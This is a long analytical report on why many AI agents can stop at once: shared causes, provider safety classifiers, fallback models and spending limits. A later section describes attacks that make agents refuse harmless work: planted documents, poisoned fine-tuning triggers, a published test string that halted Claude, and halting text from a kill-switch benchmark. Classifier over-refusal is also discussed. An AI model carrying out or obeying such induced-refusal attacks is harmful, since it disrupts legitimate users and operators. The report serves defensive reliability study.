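Improving the safeguard can raise the correlation. If engineers halve the rate of stops in ordinary hours, from 0.92% to 0.46%, the overall false-positive rate falls by almost half. But the signal still stops 8,000 agents, so a larger share of the remaining stops happen together, and *ρ* rises from 0.063 to about 0.12. The audit by Toups and colleagues suggests that this may be common in practice.

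Watching the whole fleet is better, but it takes a long time. There is a 37% chance that no signal appears in 1,000 hours of observation. In that case, the measured correlation would be close to zero, and the record would contain no evidence that the agents can all stop at once.

### How reliability engineers handle the same problem

Common-cause failure analysis, the established method for this problem, begins by identifying groups of components that one event could disable. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand and Lundteigen divide the shared cause into a root cause, which starts the failure, and a coupling factor, which makes several components vulnerable to it. In the payment example, removing either the root cause (the unfamiliar error code) or the coupling factor (the shared rule against uncertain retries)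 would prevent the joint stop.

The most widely used calculation is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. (It is unrelated to the beta distribution.) It splits a component's failure rate *λ* into an independent part and a common-cause part, and defines *β* as the common-cause share:

β = common-cause failure rate ÷ total failure rate

Consider two pressure sensors, either of which can shut a plant down. Each fails silently about five times in a million hours, and technicians test both once a year. If *τ* is the time between tests, the chance that both sensors are out of order when the plant needs them is approximately

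[(1−β)λτ]² ÷ 3 + βλτ ÷ 2

With *β* = 0, this comes to about 1 in 1,560. With *β* = 5%, it is about 1 in 600. Common-cause failures then account for about two-thirds of the risk, although they make up only one failure in 20. Adding a third identical sensor nearly eliminates the risk from independent failures but leaves the common-cause risk unchanged.

In the common-signal fleet, *β* is the share of an agent's stops that the signal causes, *qs* ÷ *p*, or about 8%. That would be a normal value in industry. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist of 37 questions in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, that gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves and switches they control. They also report criticism that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the standard does not explain its scores. The sources considered here contain no comparable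 checklist for agents, and writing one would be hard until someone has recorded enough joint stops to test it.

In the beta-factor model, a common cause disables every component in the group. For this fleet, the model would predict that all 10,000 agents stop about once in 1,250 hours, instead of 8,000 agents once in 1,000 hours. That approximation is reasonable here but would be poor for a signal that stops only a fifth of the agents.

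W. E. Vesely's 1977 binomial failure rate model has the same structure as the common-signal model and allows for partial failures. Shocks arrive at random at a certain rate, and each component fails in a shock with a fixed probability, independently of the others. Rausand and Lundteigen give an example in which three components each have a 20% chance of failing in a shock. All three fail in 0.8% of shocks, and at least two fail in 10.4%. The same calculation applies to 10,000 agents.

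Both models treat the components in a group as interchangeable, but the agents in a fleet are not. A fault in one payment service can stop only the agents that use it, so if 2,000 agents use it, the relevant *N* is 2,000. The same agent may also belong to a group that shares a safety classifier and another that shares an instruction template. An analyst would have to estimate *q* and *s* separately for each group.

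Some common causes also act slowly. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish sudden shocks from periods of greater stress, such as heat or vibration, during which components fail one after another. If a popular web service is slow for a day, agents that use it may reach their time limits at different hours. Counting stops per hour would then make the event look smaller than counting them per day.

### What data would give *q* and *s*

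The probability that an agent stops when the signal appears, *s*, is the easier of the two to estimate. Estimating it requires the number of agents that received the signal, the number of those that stopped, and the rule that stopped each one. Without the number that received the signal, a log of 800 stops could represent 80% of 1,000 agents or 8% of 10,000.

An experiment can also measure *s*. Researchers could copy the settings of 100 varied deployments into a test environment, send every copy the same error message or news report, and count how many stop. If the true value of *s* is 80%, the estimate would typically be within about four percentage points of it. The test has to use real operators' instructions and limits, since a hundred copies with identical settings would show only how one deployment behaves.

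A real event involving 10,000 agents would give an even more precise figure, but only for that signal. The next signal might be a price error instead of a payment fault and stop 10% of the fleet. The 10,000-agent event therefore counts as only one observation when estimating how *s* varies between signals.

Estimating *q* requires a long record of how often such signals appear, which experiments cannot provide. Rausand and Lundteigen note that the shock rate in the binomial failure rate model is hard to estimate because it requires a record of every shock, including those that caused no failures. Engineers tend to report failures, and agent operators probably do too. If operators record only the signals that stopped many agents, they will underestimate *q* and overestimate *s*.

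Even a complete record must be very long to show precisely how often signals occur. One signal in 1,000 hours is statistically compatible with a true rate between about once a week and once in four and a half years. If no signal appears, the highest plausible value of *q*, by a standard rule, is 3 divided by the number of hours observed. Showing that a signal comes less often than once in 10,000 hours would therefore take about 30,000 hours without a signal, or almost three and a half years. Providers usually release a new model well before then, and its *s* may be different.

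Pooling records would help providers and operators count the agents that stop at once. The provider can see refusals by its own classifier across the fleet, but it may not know when an operator's program halts a task or reaches its budget. Each operator sees those stops only in its own deployment. The nuclear industry had a similar shortage of data, and several countries have pooled their records of common-cause failures since 1994. A pooled log for agents would need precise times as well as hourly totals, because 8,000 stops in an hour could come from a common signal or from some agents' stops causing others to stop.

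### A loss that a larger fleet does not dilute

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses the same kind of model to study losses instead of stops. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the views in the paper are their own. The second chapter considers a fleet of agents built on one model, in which each agent causes some harm independently and an occasional common shock, such as a faulty model update, adds harm across the whole fleet.

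Their measure of risk is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. In their main example, independent harm averages 0.15 per agent, in units where the common shock adds 1. The shock occurs in 3% of episodes, so the expected loss per agent is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18.

As the fleet grows, the independent harms average out, and the loss per agent approaches 1.15 when the shock occurs and 0.15 when it does not. The worst 5% of episodes then consist of the 3% with a shock and another 2% without one:

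(3% × 1.15 + 2% × 0.15) ÷ 5% = 0.75

This is more than four times the expected loss, and adding agents does not lower it. Nagaraj and Lee obtained 0.752 in a simulation with 2,048 agents. When they removed the common shock, the figure fell towards the expected loss as the fleet grew, as an insurer hopes will happen when it pools separate risks.

The same argument applies to stops. In the common-signal fleet, the worst 0.1% of hours are the signal hours, and on average 80% of agents stop in them, whether the fleet has ten thousand agents or ten million. Over the worst 1% of hours, the average falls to about 9% of the fleet, because nine-tenths of those hours are ordinary. Both averages are correct, but a service with ten thousand agents that sized its reserve for 900 stopped agents would be badly short when 8,000 stopped.

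The chapter also analyzes agents that respond to one another. If each agent adds half of its peers' average harm to its own, the expected loss and the floor both double. A floor can appear even when no two agents share a model, if they influence one another more strongly in bad times. Nagaraj and Lee call that condition a conjecture because no experiment has tested it.

The central theorem is sound, but much of its conclusion follows from its assumptions. A shock that adds harm across the whole fleet cannot average out. The theorem shows what happens if such shocks exist, but not how often they occur. Nagaraj and Lee describe their paper as preliminary and their parameters as illustrative, so the 3% and the 0.75 are not estimates for any real fleet. They acknowledge that an operator may have seen one fleet-wide event or none, so "the most important parameter is the least estimable".

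## Refusals and safety classifiers across a fleet

Most events that affect a whole fleet are hard to count, but a provider's change to the safety classifier that reads every agent's traffic has a date and is sometimes announced. The effect on an agent depends on how it receives a refusal and what its program does next.

### From the request to the stop signal

Suppose a firm that makes booking software for dentists has an agent repair its login page. The agent has converted the stored passwords to a new format and now asks the model to rewrite the code that checks them. No patient can log in until that code is ready.

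The agent's program sends the model the whole task so far, including the operator's instructions, the files the agent has read and the results of earlier steps. An input classifier reads this text and can block it before the model responds. If the text passes, the model may still decline because of its training. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier can cut it off partway. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) describes classifiers that check both what users ask for and what the model produces.

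According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's block reaches the program as a normal response with "stop_reason" set to "refusal", a policy category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. A refusal that comes from the model's training is ordinary text. An Anthropic billing guide instead puts both under the same stop reason, so a careful programmer would check for either form.

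A refusal counts as a successful response, so a monitor that tracks only errors will miss it. Requests that an operator submits in bulk also come back marked as succeeded when the classifier has refused them. All of an operator's agents could be refused while the operator's dashboard shows no fault. OpenAI uses an error code instead, and its *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the error can arrive in the middle of an answer.

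### Where the half-finished task is left

Many programs retry a failed call. When a classifier caused the failure, Anthropic warns that the same model will usually refuse the same request again. Moving on to the next step doesn't help either, because the flagged text is still in the history sent with every call. Anthropic therefore tells developers to remove or rephrase the part that caused the refusal, or to clear the history.

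Clearing the history does little harm in a chat, but an agent's history is often its only record of what it has done. If the dental firm's agent starts again with an empty history, it may convert the passwords a second time. Removing only the offending passage would be safer, but the refusal includes only a policy category, and the passage could be in a file the agent read 40 steps earlier.

If the program only ends the run, the new passwords remain alongside the old login code, and patients stay locked out. If the output classifier cut the answer off mid-command, the program also has to discard the fragment instead of running it.

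An agent can recover more easily if it learns why it was stopped. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an optional reviewer for actions outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it may work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes this reviewer as a second agent that approves or denies these actions in place of the user. When the reviewer denies an action, Codex gives the main agent the reason and tells it not to pursue the same result by another route. The main agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user.

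According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. Until then, the agent keeps its history and can explain what is missing. But if the reviewer wrongly denies a necessary step, such as uploading the finished code, the task will remain unfinished even if the agent explains what is missing.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows have only a small chance of being harmful. It calls these requests the *safety margin*. The classifiers also block clearly dangerous requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to find security vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders need to do.

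The margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through. It also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards), because someone who tricks the classifier slightly may only reach the probably harmless band. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any previous launch. It expected the extra refusals to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

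A margin can produce far more false positives than correct blocks because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a wider margin raises these rates to 99.9% and 2%, the classifier blocks about one more harmful request and about 10,000 more harmless ones. The wider margin could still be worth having if that one extra request would have led to an attack on a hospital.

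The classifier blocks harmless requests inside the margin by design, so engineers can remove these false positives only by narrowing the margin or building a classifier that separates harmless from harmful requests more accurately. Until they do, agents at different firms that send similar harmless requests inside the margin will all be blocked.

### One new classifier for every deployment

Amazon researchers found they could prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Their report led to the government order that took the model out of service on 12 June 2026. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

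The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it does not show how well the classifier stops other jailbreaks or how often it blocks legitimate work. By Anthropic's own account, the security gain was modest. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 had not been dangerous, but if its tests are right, many programmers now get more refusals in exchange for blocking something that other models would do anyway.

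The provider runs the classifier, so an operator has nothing to install and normally cannot keep the old version after an update. An operator that returned to Fable 5 on 1 July could use the same model name and instructions as before and still get more refusals on the same work. Its tests from 10 June would not have shown this increase.

The change interrupted no tasks on Fable 5, because the model had been offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic restored access through its own services first and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. The classifiers still apply when customers buy the model from another company. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, includes a sample response in which Fable 5 returns no text because a request triggered the restrictions on cyber content.

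If a provider made the same kind of change to a model in use, the change would reach agents partway through their tasks. It would then be a shared cause of blocked requests, even if nothing unusual had happened outside the fleet. The share of agents affected would depend on how many send requests that the old classifier allowed and the new one blocks. A bakery's ordering agent might never send one, while an agent that maintains login code might send several an hour.

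### What one percentage point does to a long task

Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for either the old or the new classifier. An Anthropic support page lists the categories with the lowest rates as of September 2026, also without figures: biology, frontier language model development, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). The list does not include cybersecurity, the category that coding agents are most likely to trigger.

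Over-refusal benchmarks, which are test sets of harmless requests that look harmful, can show which of two classifiers makes fewer mistakes on difficult cases. They do not provide the missing rate, because most of an agent's calls look far less suspicious than the requests in these tests.

Even without a published rate, we can calculate how much a small change matters. Let *f* be the probability that a classifier wrongly blocks one call. If an agent makes 200 calls in a task and the blocks are independent, then:

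probability of at least one wrong block = 1 − (1 − f)^200

| Original false-positive rate per call | Tasks with at least one wrong block | After a rise of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 89% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 1% | 87% | 98% |

At each of these starting rates, the rise causes at least one wrong block in about 87% of the tasks that would otherwise have had none. At a rate of 1%, someone who asks a chatbot five questions a day would be wrongly blocked about once every 20 days, but a 200-call task would have two wrong blocks on average. To keep the chance of any wrong block in such a task below 5%, the classifier could wrongly block at most about one call in 3,900.

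Calls are probably not blocked independently, though, because flagged text stays in the agent's history and can block later calls too. If each flagged passage blocks ten calls before the program removes it, a false-positive rate of 1% affects about 18% of tasks instead of 87%. If the classifier blocks every call in some tasks and none in the rest, only 1% of tasks are affected, but those tasks can't be done at all. A per-call rate is therefore of limited use to an operator who doesn't also know the share of tasks affected.

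The fleet-wide average can also hide large differences between deployments. If coding agents make a fifth of a fleet's calls and receive all the additional false positives, a rise of one percentage point in the fleet's false-positive rate means a rise of five points for coding agents. If their blocks are independent, almost every 200-call coding task will be blocked at least once.

Wrong blocks would also begin soon after the change. If the rate rises by one percentage point and the extra blocks are independent, half of the agents running at the time will hit a wrong block within 69 calls, or 23 minutes at one call every 20 seconds. Many agents that stop at the first refusal would therefore stop within the same half hour, at different steps of their tasks.

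### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic reduces this harm with a fallback. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. In 2025, Anthropic suggested that customers who often got refusals from Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 switch to an older model themselves.

An agent built on Anthropic's API gets the automatic retry only if the operator asks for it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* (2026) explains that operators can do this by naming a fallback model in the request. Without that setting, or a retry in the operator's own software, the agent gets only the refusal.

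According to the documentation for a testing tool from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, a request falls back to the next model in the chain only if a classifier blocks it, not if the model refuses because of its training. If every model in the chain has a classifier that blocks the request, the program receives the final refusal.

When a request is wrongly blocked, falling back to a weaker model is clearly better than stopping. The dental firm's agent keeps its history and gets its login code from Opus 4.8. Anthropic also gives up little security, because the block exists to keep users from abilities that the weaker model lacks.

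The drawback is lower quality, which is harder to notice than a stopped task. Opus 4.8 may write login code that works for most patients but fails for those with an accented letter in their name. Anthropic marks the response to show that another model answered, but if the agent works overnight, the notice may go unread in a log. When a classifier change sends thousands of tasks to Opus 4.8 at once, copies of the same weaker model handle them all and tend to make the same mistakes. The operators see finished tasks and may not discover the shared error until weeks later.

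Fallback also concentrates traffic. Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, which describes a discount for retrying a refused request, lists Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, and only Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Opus 5. The current edition of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* includes Opus 5, but not Opus 4.8, among the models whose own classifiers can decline a request. Four firms that chose four different models could therefore all end up relying on Opus 4.8 at the same time.

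Suppose Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 receive the same number of requests directly, and 1% of Fable 5's are normally redirected to Opus 4.8. If a classifier change raises that share to 30%, the load on Opus 4.8 rises by about 29%. If Opus 4.8 lacks the capacity, some tasks will stop despite being redirected, and some that never involved Fable 5 may stop too.

### Accidental false positives on record

Anthropic's statement about the new Fable 5 classifier is good evidence that a provider can raise false positives across a fleet, but Anthropic did so knowingly. Accidental increases are harder to establish because developers often confirm that something went wrong without saying how large the problem was.

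In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026), OpenAI announced new cyber safeguards and a pilot scheme for people who do defensive work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers reroute high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, its coding model at the time, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged that the system might occasionally flag legitimate work, or work unrelated to security. It expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number.

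Some of these checks applied to whole accounts, and affected users could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity. At first, only the newest test version of Codex's command-line program notified users when OpenAI had rerouted a request. Users of other versions could check their request logs for the name of the model that had answered. OpenAI said it planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on single requests, which would prevent one mistaken flag from sending an account's unrelated requests to a weaker model.

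Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide for Codex users, cites four complaints of false flags from the project's public issue tracker, one from February and three from April. One came from a user reorganising the code for an ordinary user interface. OpenAI's collaborators on the project thanked that user and said the report would help them tune the classifier, so OpenAI was still adjusting the system. The complaints do not establish that OpenAI wrongly rerouted large numbers of users at once. They also cannot provide a rate of false flags, since most people who meet one probably never report it.

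Under OpenAI's current API rules, one user's suspicious activity can still stop many agents. If traffic exceeds certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole organisation's access to a model, unless the organisation labels each request with an identifier for the end user. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only that user, after a human review and warnings. A firm that runs agents for 300 customers without identifiers could lose the model for all of them because of one customer's legitimate security test.

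The program around the model can also produce false warnings. In April 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.117 of Claude Code, its coding agent, with a fix for subagents "incorrectly flagging file reads with a malware warning" when they ran on a different model from the main agent. Subagents are helpers to which the main agent hands parts of a task. Users had reported that text added by Claude Code was making agents refuse ordinary edits, but in the release notes Anthropic confirmed only the false warnings and gave no count of the agents affected. The condition that triggered the fault is also relevant to fallback, which likewise uses two models on one task.

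In a further case, a change to the written instructions that the Codex reviewer follows made it worse. Daniel Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026) dates the faulty version to 9 July and describes the result as a wave of false positives. It quotes OpenAI's release note of 13 July, which says that OpenAI restored the reviewer's earlier policy "after rolling back a prompting regression". The quoted words confirm the fault but not the false positives, because they do not specify whether the reviewer had blocked too much or too little. OpenAI repaired the reviewer by releasing a new version of the program, so users who had not yet installed the faulty version were probably unaffected.

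## Refusals and halts caused on purpose

When a safeguard stops harmless work, it is usually by accident. But someone who knows what triggers the safeguard can stop agents deliberately by putting the trigger in text they will read.

### What the attacker wants and needs

An attacker may only want an agent to stop working. A thief might want a bank's fraud-monitoring agents out of action for an hour, or a ticket tout might want rival buyers' agents to halt just as a sale opens. Stopping an agent is easier than hijacking it, the better-known attack, in which planted text makes the agent do something harmful, such as forwarding customer records. The attacker does not have to control what the agent does after it stops. A cautious agent protects itself against hijacking by refusing, but that defense does not work here because the attacker wants the agent to refuse.

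At minimum, an attacker needs to be able to write something that agents read, such as a product review, a support ticket or a web page. An attacker with more access could alter the instruction template that an operator's software adds to every request, or tamper with the examples used to fine-tune the model.

A shared model helps the attacker in two ways. If 2,000 agents read the same supplier's price page and text planted there stops 80% of them, the attacker has stopped 1,600 agents with no more work than it takes to stop one. The attacker can also rent the same model and test the text privately first. In the earlier calculations, *q* was the probability that a common signal appears in a given hour, but an attacker picks the hour, so a record of past accidents is a poor guide to *q*.

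### The first tests

The idea of using a safeguard's false positives in an attack dates from October 2024, when a team at the University of Michigan posted the first version of *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025). The team added a short piece of text to harmless requests, including general questions, programming problems and logic puzzles, and counted how often the safeguard flagged them as unsafe. In their scenario, the attacker has altered the victim's template through a software flaw or a phishing message, so every request the victim sends contains the added text.

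| Safeguard | What the attacker could see | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a free safety classifier | Its internal parameters | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Only its answers | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Only its answers | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Only its answers | 15.5% |

These figures are for text at the end of the request. The attack also succeeded about 20 percentage points more often on Llama Guard 3 than on the first Llama Guard, even though Llama Guard 3 is newer. Text designed for Llama Guard 3 caused its predecessor, Llama Guard 2, to block 65.8% of requests, but caused GPT-4o to block only 0.7%, so an attacker using this method would have needed to know which safeguard a fleet used.

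The team also tried poisoned fine-tuning. After training on 20 examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless requests that contained an innocuous trigger sentence, while GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

All these models are now old. The requests were at most about 3,000 characters long, and the attack worked best on short ones. An agent halfway through a task sends far more text. The attack's low success rate on GPT-4o could have suggested that the problem would fade as models improved.

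### One planted document and nine models

Newer measurements show that only the cruder methods have become less effective. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that answer questions from documents they look up. The attacker adds one document per question to a source that accepts outside contributions, such as a wiki. The document describes invented risks related to the subject, so that a harmless question appears dangerous or unlawful to answer, but it does not tell the model to refuse.

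The planted documents stopped GPT-5.2 from answering between 68.5% and 94.5% of harmless questions, depending on the question set. Across all nine models and all sets, the lowest rate was 46.0%. An older method based on blunt malicious instructions blocked 74.8% of one set on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, but only 5.6% on GPT-5.2. The counts include both refusals on safety grounds and responses in which the model said it was unable to answer.

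The attacker did not need access to the target model. GPT-5.2 wrote the documents, and the team usually tested drafts on DeepSeek-V3.2 until one caused a refusal. When the team tested drafts on Llama 3 8B instead, the documents still blocked 85.2% of the questions in one set when used against DeepSeek-V3.2. A firm that keeps its choice of model secret therefore gains little protection from this method.

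Different models also tended to refuse because of the same documents. Li and colleagues counted how many of the nine models each document blocked. The variance of this count was 3.2 times what it would be if the models were independent. By the variance formula for a fleet, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.28 between two models. Whether a document blocked other developers' models also predicted fairly well whether it would block a given model.

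Li and colleagues attribute this to *alignment homogeneity*, their term for developers training their models to refuse in broadly the same categories of risk. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a mechanism that could contribute, in which models learn during safety training to associate harmless cues with refusal because the cues appear in harmful examples. The overlap is only partial, however. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, also found that harmful text among retrieved documents makes models refuse harmless questions, but the size of the effect depended on how each developer had trained its model.

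Each of Li's documents targets a single question, so an attacker has to guess what agents will look up. This is easy if thousands of purchasing agents check the same supplier's terms every morning, but hard if every agent asks something different. Each test also ended after one answer, whereas an agent that cannot answer one question may be able to skip it and continue.

### The test string that made Claude refuse

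For a time, anyone could make Claude refuse, without designing an attack, by including a fixed string of characters in a prompt. Anthropic published the string in its documentation so that developers could test how their software handled refusals, preferably without writing a dangerous request. Developers needed this test because, starting with the Claude 4 models, a classifier could cut off an answer partway through, and Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* warned that the refusal signal came with no message for the user.

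Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains how outsiders could misuse the string, and credits Austin Parker with the original research. The string worked anywhere in the model's context, including text the operator had not written. A customer could type it into a form, or an agent could pick it up from a support ticket, a wiki page or an error log. In a shared chat, one participant could stop the model for everyone.

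As with other flagged text, the refusal persisted because the string stayed in the saved history that the program sends with every call. Restarting the agent did not help if the program reloaded the same history.

The string was a nearly perfect common signal for agents on the affected models. The halt did not depend on the model's judgement, so differences in temperature or operators' instructions, which can make agents respond differently in close cases, would probably not have mattered. An outsider could also tell that a service ran on Claude if the string stopped it. Frichette lists one real use of the technique, in malware, but does not report many agents stopping at once.

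Frichette calls the string an integration risk, not a vulnerability in Claude, because the trouble arose when operators let untrusted text into the model's context. This seems too generous to Anthropic. Agents are useful largely because they read untrusted text, and a test trigger that worked only with a developer's own test key would have served the same purpose. Only Anthropic could make the string harmless for everyone, although each operator could filter it out. Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026.

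### Text meant to stop malicious agents

People sometimes have good reason to stop someone else's agent. A website's owner, for example, may find an agent collecting members' email addresses and not know who runs it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests whether text on the website can halt such an agent. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 malicious prompts, for purposes such as harassment and scanning for security weaknesses, and 250 harmless tasks for comparison. The researchers placed the halting text on the second page each agent visited, so every agent that had not already refused its task read it.

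They compared four kinds of text: a direct command to stop, a notice citing real computer-misuse laws, a string of characters optimized by machine, and a passage found by automated search that leads the model to conclude that its task is illegitimate. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| Text on the page | Malicious runs halted by the text | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 78.7% |
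| Direct command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Passage found by search | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Machine-optimized string | 6.1% | 48.4% |

Every text disrupted legitimate agents. The command and the legal notice left them able to do almost nothing. Among the texts that halted many malicious runs, even the least disruptive reduced harmless completions by 56.7 percentage points. The machine-optimized string did less damage, mainly because it had little effect on any agent.

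The middle column understates how well the texts worked, because GPT-5.2 often refused a malicious task before reaching the page. Among runs of the ordinary text-only agent that did reach it, the command halted 96.6%, the passage found by search 82.8% and the legal notice 73.5%. The same texts prevented agents from completing 99%, 72% and 98%, respectively, of the harmless tasks they would otherwise have completed. A failed task is not quite the same as a halt, but on these figures the legal notice stopped a larger share of harmless runs than malicious ones. Only the passage found by search appeared to stop malicious runs more often than harmless ones.

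Selective halting is difficult because a website's owner writes one text for every visitor without knowing what each agent is there to do. The agent must decide whether the text applies to its task, and a malicious operator can disguise that task. One KILLBENCH prompt presents the mass collection of contact details as a wedding planner's search for suppliers, and a real wedding planner might give an agent almost the same instructions.

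Malicious operators can also tell their agents to ignore halting text. On Grok 4.3, the passage found by search halted 71.3% of runs without such an instruction and 31.1% with it. Honest operators have less reason to give this instruction, so their agents may be the ones that stop.

Lee and colleagues suggest writing texts that state which tasks must stop, and having the automated search penalize texts that disrupt harmless agents. They also suggest using the text only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. That restriction would limit the damage, but a harmless agent making a payment would still stop. Page text also carries no proof of who wrote it, whereas a provider's official stop mechanism can check who gave the order.

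An attacker who wants to stop harmless agents does not need a selective text, so one that fails as a kill switch because it also halts harmless agents may work well as an attack. How well it works depends on the model. Averaged over the four texts and the agent set-ups tested, 46.2% of the malicious runs that reached the text halted on GPT-5.2, compared with 8.9% on Gemma 4. These results come from single runs, and the tests with harmless tasks used only GPT-5.2. The real effect would be smaller, because some agents would never visit the page or would remove the text before the model read it.

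### Defences and what they cost

An operator can remove a known string with a simple search, as Frichette recommended for the Claude test string. Ordinary prose is much harder to filter. Li and colleagues tried several defences with GPT-5.2. None gave strong protection on every question set, and some barely helped on any. A fake-news detector reduced the share of blocked questions from 76.3% to 53.7% on one set, but only from 68.5% to 67.3% on another. Rewording the question had little effect on the first set but reduced the share to 43.8% on the second. A filter for planted instructions slightly increased the share on both sets. The filters sometimes removed useful documents and kept the planted one, which left the model with less reason to answer.

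Making the safeguard itself less sensitive to added text can have even worse side effects. Zhang and colleagues tested two such methods on the classifiers in their study. The attack still succeeded at least 40% of the time. The classifiers also caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and, even without an attack, flagged more than 10% of harmless ones. An operator that adopted either method would give up protection against real misuse for only partial protection against induced stops.

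Another approach is to separate data from instructions, so that the agent treats everything it reads on a web page as information and takes orders only from its operator. This should help against a planted command to stop, but not much against Li's documents, which contain no command but give the model false information that seems to justify a refusal. Separation also does not help if a safety classifier reads the whole context and blocks it regardless of where each passage came from. An agent that ignores every stop notice on a web page will also ignore genuine ones.

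If a refusal has already happened, the program can remove the passage that caused it and resume. It can find the passage by removing half of the outside text, trying again and narrowing the search. If one of 40 passages caused the refusal, this takes about six calls, or about 48,000 for 8,000 stopped agents. A provider may mistake repeated attempts with flagged text for someone probing its classifier. The larger risk is that the program removes a true warning. If a supplier's page says that a chemical is under recall and the program deletes that passage because it caused the refusal, the agent may order the chemical. A person should therefore check what the program removed before the agent does anything irreversible.

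Passing the task to another model avoids the search, but lets the attacker influence which model does the work. If the fallback model is weaker, it may also be easier to hijack. Li's results suggest that the fallback model will often refuse too. Maskey and colleagues instead adjust the model's internal state as it runs, which reduced wrongful refusals in their tests while preserving legitimate ones. An operator that rents a model cannot do this, so the provider would have to.

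Alarms on sudden rises in refusals are easy to set up, and Frichette recommends them together with isolating any session that keeps refusing. Suppose an operator has 20 agents that each stop in 0.92% of ordinary hours, independently of one another. An alarm that goes off when five or more stop in the same hour would do so by chance only about once in a million hours. But a quarter of the agents would already have stopped by then, and the alarm would not show whether they were right to stop. An attacker may also avoid triggering it. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies attacks that produce evasive answers instead of open refusals, which an alarm that counts only refusals would probably miss. Counting completed tasks as well would help, though a drop in completions takes longer to appear.

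Operators also have to decide what happens when a safety check does not finish. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that planted text can keep a model-based safety checker reasoning for so long that other agents sharing it have to wait. In one test, throughput fell by 23.3%. The team then tried a 30-second limit on each check in a simulated web shop, where agents completed five of ten tasks when there was no attack. Under attack, they completed three tasks when the program blocked actions whose checks timed out and six when it allowed them, but in the second case one agent submitted a payment that no safety check had approved.

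## Halt conditions and spending stops

Many agents can also stop together when a counter in each agent's program reaches its limit, even if nobody has planted anything and no text looks dangerous.

### How these rules are written

A halt condition or spending stop needs something to count, a limit, and an action to take at the limit. Programs commonly count steps, errors, denied actions, elapsed time, tokens or money. At the limit, the program may pause the task, end it, or roll it back by undoing the steps already taken.

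Anthropic's *Session budgets*, part of the documentation for agents that Anthropic hosts, describes a spending cap that pauses a session, which is one run of an agent. The operator sets the cap in dollars at the start of the session. Before each request to the model, the platform adds up the session's cost so far and pauses the session if the total has reached the cap. A request already under way finishes, so the final cost can slightly exceed the cap. The agent's history and working files remain, and the session resumes automatically when the operator raises or removes the cap.

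Anthropic's toolkit for building agents into other software lets operators limit the money an agent spends or the number of turns in which it uses a tool. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, both limits are off by default, and reaching either one ends the run with an error result.

Sometimes the provider chooses the limit. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the program goes back to asking the user for approval. Users cannot change these numbers. In an automated run with no user to ask, the blocked action does not go ahead, but the agent continues working.

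Cloud companies offer similar spending caps. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a monthly cap on one service, such as access to Gemini models, in one project. When estimated spending exceeds the cap, Google blocks new requests but finishes those in progress. It lifts the block on the first day of the next month, unless the customer does so earlier.

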